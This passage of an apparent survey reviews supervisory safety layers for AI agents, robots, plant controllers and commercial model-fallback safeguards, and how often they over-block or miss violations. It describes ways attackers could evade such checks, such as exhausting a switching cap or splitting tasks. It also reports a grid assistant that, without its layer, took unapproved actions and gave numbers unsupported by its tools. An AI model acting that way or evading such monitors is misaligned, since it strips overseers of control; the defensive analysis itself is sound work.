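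Every test included a planted claim, so the study doesn't directly measure how much the layer disrupts normal work. The closest substitute is the test in which the claim had no persuasive wording, because undefended teams mostly ignored it. Depending on the framework, teams with strict screening safely completed 92.5% to 97.5% of those tasks. Teams with the whole-message guardrail safely completed only 8.3% to 44.2%, so the guardrail disrupted much of the work even when there was little harm to prevent.

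Screening was less reliable in LangGraph. When the false claim looked like an urgent security notice, all three modes completed 76.7% of tasks safely, so the strict mode's extra checks did not improve the rate. Safe completion means only that the result is usable and free of the planted claim, and the result may still be wrong in other respects.

The layer slows the spread of a claim but may not reverse it. In the model fitted to LangGraph, the number of agents holding the claim initially grows by 65% per round without the layer, 12% with light screening and 7% with strict screening. By the end of the tests, the claim had reached 80% of agents without the layer, 18% with light screening and 4% with strict screening. A longer project would give the claim more time to spread.

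### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict version one at a time:

| Version | Results free of the claim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Messages not split into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| No blocking or rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Without blocking, the layer still examined the claims and used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended team, but prevented almost nothing. Detecting a false claim is useful only if the layer can keep other agents from building on it. Blocking also needs good detection, since containment was only 14.4% without screening.

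Early correction limits how much work the team has to redo. In a separate test, agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work by the time a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds by the time it came at step 6.

### A safety layer that stopped the robot

A layer can also prevent violations by stopping all work. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, found that their own safety layer for simulated robot arms did this. The layer slows movements that are too fast and, near the edge of the workspace, cancels the part of a movement that points outwards. When the robot's hand is in or within 8 cm of a keep-out zone, the layer sets the whole command to zero, including the gripper command.

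They ran 50 episodes of each task with the layer and 50 without it, and injected unsafe commands into both:

| Task | Violations without layer | Violations with layer | Violations removed | Actions set to zero | Success without / with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Stack two blocks | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
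| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sort three objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

The zone was wrongly placed in the middle of the area where the arm has to work. Its settings described a small square at the origin of the coordinate system, which the 8 cm margin widened to 26 cm. The rule ignores height, so it also blocked the space above the square. It also ignores the direction of movement, so once the hand had entered the zone, no command could move it out.

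In an earlier evaluation, the software also failed to pass the hand's position to the layer, which used the default coordinates (0, 0, 0) instead. That point lies inside the zone, so the layer blocked every action wherever the arm was. Nobody noticed because the evaluation recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not completed tasks. The results in the table come from tests with the correct position, in which the misplaced zone alone still stopped the robot.

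The success rates are weak evidence. Only the two-arm task had any successes without the layer, and 2% of 50 episodes is a single episode. Four of the other tasks used randomly initialised controllers, which were unlikely to complete anything. The share of actions set to zero is much stronger evidence that the layer prevented work. The same study also trained a controller whose best success rates on the two-arm task were 87% to 100%. Running that controller with the layer on would have been a better test of how much work the layer prevents.

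### What a proportionate correction would have done

Suppose the hand is 10 cm to the right of the zone's centre, inside the widened zone, and the controller commands it to move left, rise slightly and close the gripper. The layer cancels the whole command. The smallest sufficient intervention would cancel only the movement to the left, and would allow any movement to the right because it leads out of the zone. The layer already works this way at the edge of the workspace.

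Such a correction alone would still have left the arm unable to reach the middle of its workspace, so the zone had to move as well. Qin and colleagues recommend replaying a movement known to be safe and successful before testing the layer against unsafe ones. If the layer blocks that movement, the layer's settings are wrong. They also recommend checking that the position the layer receives matches the one the simulator reports.

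In the two-arm task, the layer monitored only the first arm. It stopped both arms when the first was in the zone but did not detect when the second left the workspace, so 3,973 violations remained even though the layer set three quarters of the actions to zero. A better layer would check each arm separately and correct only the one about to break a rule.

### Handing over at the wrong moment

The same study shows how a change of controller can undo completed work. In one version of the two-arm task, four controllers took turns on a fixed schedule of 62 steps each. Control often changed just after the peg had gone in, and the new controller pulled it out again. The peg went in during 58 of 120 test episodes but was still there at the end of only four. Qin and colleagues then changed one rule so that the controller that inserted the peg kept control. With that change, the peg went in during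 56 episodes and stayed in during 32 of them.

A minimum dwell time determines only how soon a supervisory layer may switch models. If the layer replaces a specialist in the middle of a task, it also needs to check whether the substitute can continue from the current state.

Qin and colleagues also tested a fallback to an earlier version of a skill. They damaged 12 updates across four training runs and compared two safeguards. One was a gate that tested each update before release and rejected it if its average reward was more than 10% below that of the current version. The gate stopped all 12 damaged updates. This result was nearly certain because the researchers had made the damage larger than the threshold. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged updates, although some of those may have been worse than the current version.

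The other safeguard released every update and restored the old version if performance fell more than 15% below its recent median. It never reacted to an undamaged update, but it missed three of the 12 damaged ones. All three were in the same run, where the losses were between 6% and 13.4%. The 15% limit applies to each drop separately, so losses can add up. If a loss of 14% goes uncorrected for two updates, the lower performance becomes the new median, and a further loss of 14% can also go uncorrected.

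### Violations that begin during an action

A check before an action can't detect a problem that arises later, such as a person walking up to a moving robot. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, studied this with a simulated arm on a mobile base. Their supervisory layer checks each request in advance, monitors the action while it runs, and can pause it, reverse it or call a person.

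The advance checks stopped 96.2% of unauthorised requests, and two simpler systems with only such checks did equally well. Neither of those systems detected any violations that began during an action, so all of these continued. The full layer, which also uses monitoring, detected 61.3% of such violations, and unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases.

The miss rate mostly reflects a setting of the simulation. In each environment, the monitor randomly notices or misses a violation, with a probability the researchers set. These probabilities averaged 60%, so a detection rate of about 61% was expected. The result is weak evidence of how often a monitor with real sensors would miss a violation.

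Detection was lowest for people coming too close, at 24.8%. The layer monitors this only in the environment designated as shared with people, one of four equally likely environments, so a monitor that worked almost perfectly there would score about 25% overall. The low figure therefore reflects the monitor's scope more than its quality, though a person who enters a supposedly empty area would still have no protection.

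Qin and colleagues also varied the monitor's sensitivity. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increased detection from 40% to 96% and reduced unsafe continuation from 40% to zero, while the success rate of recoveries stayed at about 91%. The researchers warn that the highest setting would cause more false alarms, but they did not measure false alarms or completed tasks in this test, so their results can't show how sensitive the monitor should be.

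### Failing open and failing closed

If a supervisory layer crashes, loses its data or cannot reach a decision, a system that *fails open* lets actions go ahead unchecked, while one that *fails closed* blocks them. The system in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* fails closed by default. A missed violation has the same immediate effect as failing open, because the action continues.

The same supervisory layer can fail both closed and open. When the robot arm's layer received no position, it used a default that blocked everything, so it failed closed. It did not monitor the second arm, so there it failed open. Nobody had chosen either behavior. Designers should therefore decide what the layer does when each input is missing, and test this by removing the input.

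Whether it is better to fail open or closed depends on how much harm stopping does. Suppose one action in a thousand is unsafe. Failing open then does less harm on average if an unsafe action is less than a thousand times as harmful as a blocked one. This could be true of a robot sorting parcels behind a fence, but probably not of one working beside people. The harm also depends on when the robot stops. An arm that freezes while moving through empty space causes a delay, but one that freezes while holding a heavy part over a worker is dangerous. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that failing closed can cause failures when time is short.

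Failing closed is less drastic if a dependable fallback keeps running. In a chemical plant, rejecting an agent's proposal leaves the ordinary controllers and safety interlocks running, but they may be unable to handle the fault the agent was responding to.

### What follows a rejection in a chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested bounded mitigation in a simulated plant that produces about four tonnes of acetone an hour. When something breaks, a language-model agent can start a standby pump, reduce the feed or change a controller's target. It can't override the plant's 11 interlocks, which protect the equipment and in some cases shut the plant down. The agent may make at most four proposals per decision, each with at most three commands.

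A validator examines each proposal before it takes effect. The researchers compared five arrangements:

| Validator | What it accepts | After four failed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any command that the plant can carry out | Does not apply |
| Language-model judge | Proposals that a second call to the same model approves | No new action |
| Fixed checks | Proposals with valid evidence, authority and procedures | No new action |
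| Fixed checks plus simulation | As above, if a 30-minute forecast also stays within safety limits | No new action |
| Digital twin | Proposals that restore normal operation in a 30-minute forecast | The best partial remedy, if it beats doing nothing |

The last two validators both use a forecast but can reach opposite decisions. Suppose a cooling failure will shut the plant down in 8 minutes, and reducing the feed would delay the shutdown to 25 minutes. The fixed checks with simulation reject the reduction because the plant would still cross a safety limit within the half hour, so the plant gets no new action and shuts down after 8 minutes. The digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, ranks a later shutdown above an earlier one, so it can apply the reduction. It schedules another decision 10 minutes later, which leaves time to try something else.

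An absolute standard can therefore block the best available action when every option is bad. Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids this, but requires an accurate forecast. These tests had two advantages that a real plant would lack: the digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state, and the simulation paused while the agent decided.

The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without an agent, 18 ended in a plant stop, at an estimated loss of $399,000. With three of the four language models, the validated arrangements reduced the number of stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss.

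Results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, depended more on the validator. The plant stopped in 13 of 20 scenarios with no validator, seven with fixed checks and 15 with the language-model judge. The judge can change the outcome only by rejecting proposals, so the two extra stops probably came from useful proposals that it rejected or from worse ones that replaced them. The difference is small, but it shows why a validator should be tested against having no validator. Rejecting too many proposals is easier to notice here than in a classifier, because the fault continues and the plant stops.

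Some stops may have been unavoidable. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have let the plant recover. If combinations of actions don't help either, a better agent could have prevented at most one or two of the stops in each of the best arrangements.

### Approval in a power-grid control room

Some limits don't require the layer to predict anything. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for the operators of a power grid and tested it on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The language model chooses analysis tools and fills in their inputs, and a supervisory layer enforces four rules:

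- The assistant may use only tools on an approved list.
- It must stop when it reaches a fixed number of steps.
- It needs the operator's approval for any action that has effects outside the analysis, such as sending a notification.
- Every number in an answer must come directly from a tool's results.

Each approval is valid once, for one user, session, tool and set of inputs, so the model can't get approval for a harmless action and use it for a different one.

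The main test consisted of 590 runs on 118 tasks, some with misleading requests or corrupted data. The assistant completed 93.7% successfully and never broke a rule. The rules also held in all 1,416 runs of a second test with four language models. Enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out the restricted action without asking in all 45 runs that required approval. The tools' results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. The rules had therefore held because of the layer.

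An assistant that abstained on every request would also keep all four rules but would fail nearly every task, except perhaps those where refusing is the right response. The full system's 93.7% success rate therefore rules out constant abstention as the reason it broke no rules. The robot arm's violation counts could not rule out this kind of explanation.

With no violations in 1,416 runs, the true violation rate is below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. That bound covers all the rules together, and many of the runs never required an approval. If 45 runs did require one and had no violations, that would show only that unapproved actions happen in less than about 6% of such runs. The better reason to trust the approval rule is that ordinary code enforces it and the model can't bypass it. The same code can't check whether the model chose the right analysis, and about 6% of the runs in the main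 test failed their task without breaking any rule.

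## Running systems: limits in use and incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI also enforce rules in code. When an automated check flags a request to one of their strongest models, the service may pass the request to a weaker model, delay the answer for a further check, or give no answer.

The checks are designed to detect dangerous requests rather than unreliable models. A request for an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) triggers a check because the strong model might write it well. A false alarm therefore means that the check flagged a harmless request, and a missed failure means that it let a dangerous one through.

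A Simplex system falls back to a controller that engineers trust more, whereas these services fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which is less able to help a malicious user. Opus 5 is also less able to help legitimate biologists, so they usually get a worse answer after a false alarm.

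Most alarms are likely to be false if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a check flags 99 of them along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 5,000 harmless requests, and only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Switching flagged requests to another model is still worthwhile if it prevents more than about 50 times as much harm in a dangerous case as it causes in a harmless one. If refusing outright prevents the same harm but is five times as bad for a harmless user as a weaker answer, the harm prevented has to be more than about 250 times the harm of a weaker answer. A good substitute model reduces the harm from each false alarm, so a service can use a more sensitive check.

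### From an optional switch to an automatic one

In an earlier Anthropic system, the user decided whether to switch models. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, users could continue a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different safety measures. They could also rephrase the message or report a mistake.

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors automatically switched high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect only "a very small portion" of traffic. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the monitors might also affect legitimate security work while the company adjusted them. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme that verifies identity. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program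 told users about the switch, although developers could see the responding model in their request logs.

Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. The company said hidden safeguards could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false alarms. Anthropic later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

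Secrecy makes a safeguard harder to evade, because an attacker who sees every switch can keep rewording a request until no switch occurs. But a user who can't tell whether a safeguard caused a poor answer can't report a false alarm, and researchers who test the model may attribute the safeguard's effects to the model itself. Outsiders therefore had little chance of checking whether the hidden safeguards really had few false alarms.

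By late 2026, the two companies were using different approaches. Anthropic still switched models, while OpenAI relied more on extra checks, errors and temporary loss of access:

| Service | Response to a flagged request | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable in Anthropic's apps | A weaker Opus model answers | Rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
| Claude Fable through the API (the interface for developers) | Refusal, or a weaker model if the developer has enabled fallback | About an hour for later requests in the conversation |
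| GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex | A further check, after which the answer continues or the service withholds it | One request, or temporarily every request from the account |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity models through the API | Possible error, and loss of access after repeated suspicious activity | Seven days for a loss of access, unless OpenAI restores it sooner |

OpenAI lets Codex users who don't want to wait for the further check retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, rather than switching them silently. OpenAI later extended the checks to ChatGPT, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

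A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless requests that go unanswered. Suppose it clears 90% of the 5,000 harmless requests and 5% of the 99 dangerous ones in the example above. The stronger model then answers about 4,500 harmless requests after a delay, and only 500 go unanswered, but about five more dangerous requests get through.

### What limits a single switch

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how the company's apps handle flagged requests. Opus 4.8 takes over requests about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 takes over those about biology and chemistry. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Users can choose abstention over fallback in advance by turning off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

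The user can also return to Fable at any time, but the same check may be triggered again if the original request is still in the conversation. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user did not write can cause a switch. A programmer who asks for a summary of a bug report might lose the stronger model because the report contains exploit code. An attacker might plant such text on a web page to degrade other people's assistants.

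Developers who use the API have to enable fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can either accept the company's recommended substitute for each type of request or name up to three permitted models, which the service tries in order. If every model declines, the developer receives a refusal. This limits how long a system can keep trying models to get an answer.

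After a switch, the service sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. This resembles a dwell time, but its purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that the check would probably block again. A false alarm affects only one conversation, but if an agent makes one request a minute, it could send the next 60 requests to the weaker model. The drone system described earlier returned control after three clean time slots, but the API's routing rule has no such test for ending a switch early. The stronger model may still return sooner, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the routing will last the full hour.

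The limits also depend on how capable the original model is. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 and doesn't switch to another model for biology questions. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so its dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) in areas such as virology and toxicology go to Opus 5. Both models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, and no other model answers instead. A supervisory layer can therefore handle the same model's requests differently depending on the risk.

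### Changing models in the middle of an answer

A check can also fire after the model has begun to answer. If the service streams text as the model writes it, the substitute continues from the text already sent. Otherwise, the service discards the unfinished answer, and the substitute answers from the beginning.

Continuing saves time, but the substitute sees only the first model's text, not its reasoning or the results of any tools. Suppose the first model searches a database and writes "The search found two matching records:" before the check triggers the switch. The substitute then has to finish that sentence without the records. It might repeat the search, but it might also invent the records. Starting again avoids this problem but repeats some work.

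In the robot experiment, a new controller pulled out a peg that the previous one had just inserted. Language models can have similar problems if the handover omits information about work in progress. A developer who uses streaming should therefore test switches at several points in a task, especially just after the model has used a tool.

### Capacity, and why caps don't suit every system

Only a safety check can trigger Anthropic's API fallback. If the requested model is overloaded or fails, the developer gets the error. An outage of the main model therefore can't automatically send all its traffic to the substitute. Amazon's supply-chain database was overwhelmed in this way when the web servers' caches failed.

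If the substitute is overloaded, the service returns the original refusal, so the fallback fails closed. Anthropic advises developers to make sure that the substitute can handle the expected number of refusals. But the load is larger than the number of refusals, because later requests in the same conversation also go to the substitute. If the check fires once in each of 20 conversations in an hour, and each conversation contains nine further requests, the substitute has to handle 200 requests.

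A faulty check could also send far too many requests to the substitute, and a cap on switching might prevent this. A similar cap works well in Envoy, which by default ejects at most 10% of its servers. Suppose 100 servers are running at 70% of capacity, and a faulty health check flags 40 healthy ones. If Envoy ejected all 40, the other 60 would have to run at 117% of capacity to handle the same traffic. They would start to fail, and the health check would then flag them correctly. With the cap, 90 servers would remain, running at 78% of capacity.

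The more servers a health check flags at once, the more likely the flags share a cause, such as a bad software update or a fault in the check itself. A designer could therefore have the system ignore the check and use every server when the number flagged passes a second threshold. This would help if the check was wrong, but would put broken servers back into service if it was right.

Such caps would be dangerous in a system that screens for exploits or biological weapons. Once the system reached its cap, the next flagged request would go to the strong model. An attacker could use up the cap with harmless messages that look suspicious and then send the dangerous one. Capping interventions makes sense when removing too many working components is worse than leaving some bad ones in place. For dangerous requests, engineers should respond to a sudden rise in alarms by examining the check while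 it keeps running.

### How much the companies have reduced false alarms

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a check that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says a narrower check would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company accepted many false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

It then rewrote the rules that define which biology questions are safe, asked experts for comments, and retrained the check. In August 2026, it reported that these changes had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results became less likely to cause a switch, but Fable 5 still handed over much professional research. The check kept a safety margin, so it continued to flag some requests that were very probably harmless.

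Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions. Axios also reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these were the only two types of block, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity. If the 40% reduction came on top of the earlier 85% reduction, and the tests were comparable, biology blocks had fallen to about 9% of their level at launch.

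These percentages show improvement but not how common false alarms are. In Anthropic's early data for Fable 5, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, which puts a rough upper limit of 5% on sessions where a false alarm switched the model. The rate can vary widely between users. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, and a security engineer can see several switches a day.

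Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if the request concerns biology, the development of advanced language models or the extraction of internal reasoning. It says that false alarms are rare in these categories and that charging discourages people from probing the safeguards at scale. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, so harmless security users don't pay for answers they never received.

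Both companies also give verified professionals more access, which reduces false alarms without changing the check for everyone else. In the earlier example, suppose only one request in a million from verified users is dangerous. With the same check, about one alarm in 5,000 would be correct, so switching would be worthwhile only if a dangerous request did about 5,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. But a stolen account could give an attacker the same access. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI limits this risk by tying each approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product.

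### Why fewer blocks may not mean a better check

A company can reduce blocks by recognising harmless requests more accurately or by letting more requests of every kind through. In the example with a million requests, the check raises about 5,100 alarms. A 55% reduction by either method leaves about 2,300. If the check still catches the same 99 dangerous requests, all the newly allowed requests are harmless. If it instead flags 55% fewer requests of both kinds, 54 of those 99 now get through.

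According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Checking this requires a separate test for failures the safeguards miss, because random samples of ordinary traffic contain too few of them. If one unflagged request in a million is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 100,000 unflagged requests has less than a 10% chance of finding one.

Companies therefore also ask testers to attack the safeguards. Before Fable 5's release, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method of using the model as if it had no safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results show how hard skilled testers found the safeguards to defeat, but not what share of real attacks the safeguards stop, because real attackers may use other methods.

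It is even harder to establish how often a switch prevents harm. A person who asks for an exploit may be a student, a security engineer or a criminal, and the request may look the same in each case. Even if the person is a criminal, the weaker model's answer might be enough for an attack, or the criminal might find another tool. A company would need to know what the person would have done with the stronger model's answer, and it can't learn that from its own records.

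A company could still measure false alarms directly by having experts review a random sample of flagged requests. The experts could also compare the two models' answers to the harmless requests. The switch does little harm if both models correctly explain a blood test, but much more if only the stronger model can find the fault in a security program.

### Limits on a whole account

An attacker can split a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless, so both companies also look for patterns across requests. A false alarm can then affect much more of a user's work.

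If an account sends many suspicious cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI may apply further checks to every request that account sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. These checks can also delay answers on unrelated subjects. They are temporary, but no fixed duration applies to all accounts, and new suspicious activity can extend them. A security engineer whose ordinary work keeps raising false alarms could therefore remain under extra checks for a long time. Envoy, by contrast, limits each ejection to five minutes by default.

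OpenAI may go further with developers who use its cybersecurity models through the API, temporarily withdrawing access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the developer supplies a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation can lose access.

The identifiers limit the scope of the intervention without making the check less sensitive. For a company with 5,000 customers, they determine whether one person's requests can interrupt the service for the other 4,999. The restriction lasts seven days, and an organisation that believes OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for access to be restored sooner.

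In early 2026, OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases, but it still used both for GPT-5.6. Request-level checks do less damage when they are wrong, but they may miss an attack that is visible only across many requests. A supervisory layer can use the account's history to decide which requests need closer examination without blocking the account's other requests.

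### Rules for agents that can act

When a model can carry out actions, those actions need checking as well as the requests it receives. OpenAI advises developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed action with what the user has authorised. The system should deny unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them. It should also enforce separate limits on access to files and networks, keep records, and block actions if no review is available.

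These instructions are for developers, whose own supervisory layer has to put them into effect. Approval to use a cybersecurity model does not do this, and the model provider may lack information that the developer's layer has. Suppose a company hires a verified tester to look for weaknesses in one server, and the tester's agent proposes scanning a second server on the same network. The provider's check may allow the request as ordinary security work, but the developer's layer can block it because the contract covers only the first server.

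Failing closed does little harm in this case, because the tester can run the scan later. It is riskier for an agent defending a network during an attack, because the intruder can keep working while the agent waits for approval to disconnect a compromised computer. The developer could authorise some reversible actions in advance, such as disconnecting one computer for ten minutes, and require approval for anything wider or longer.
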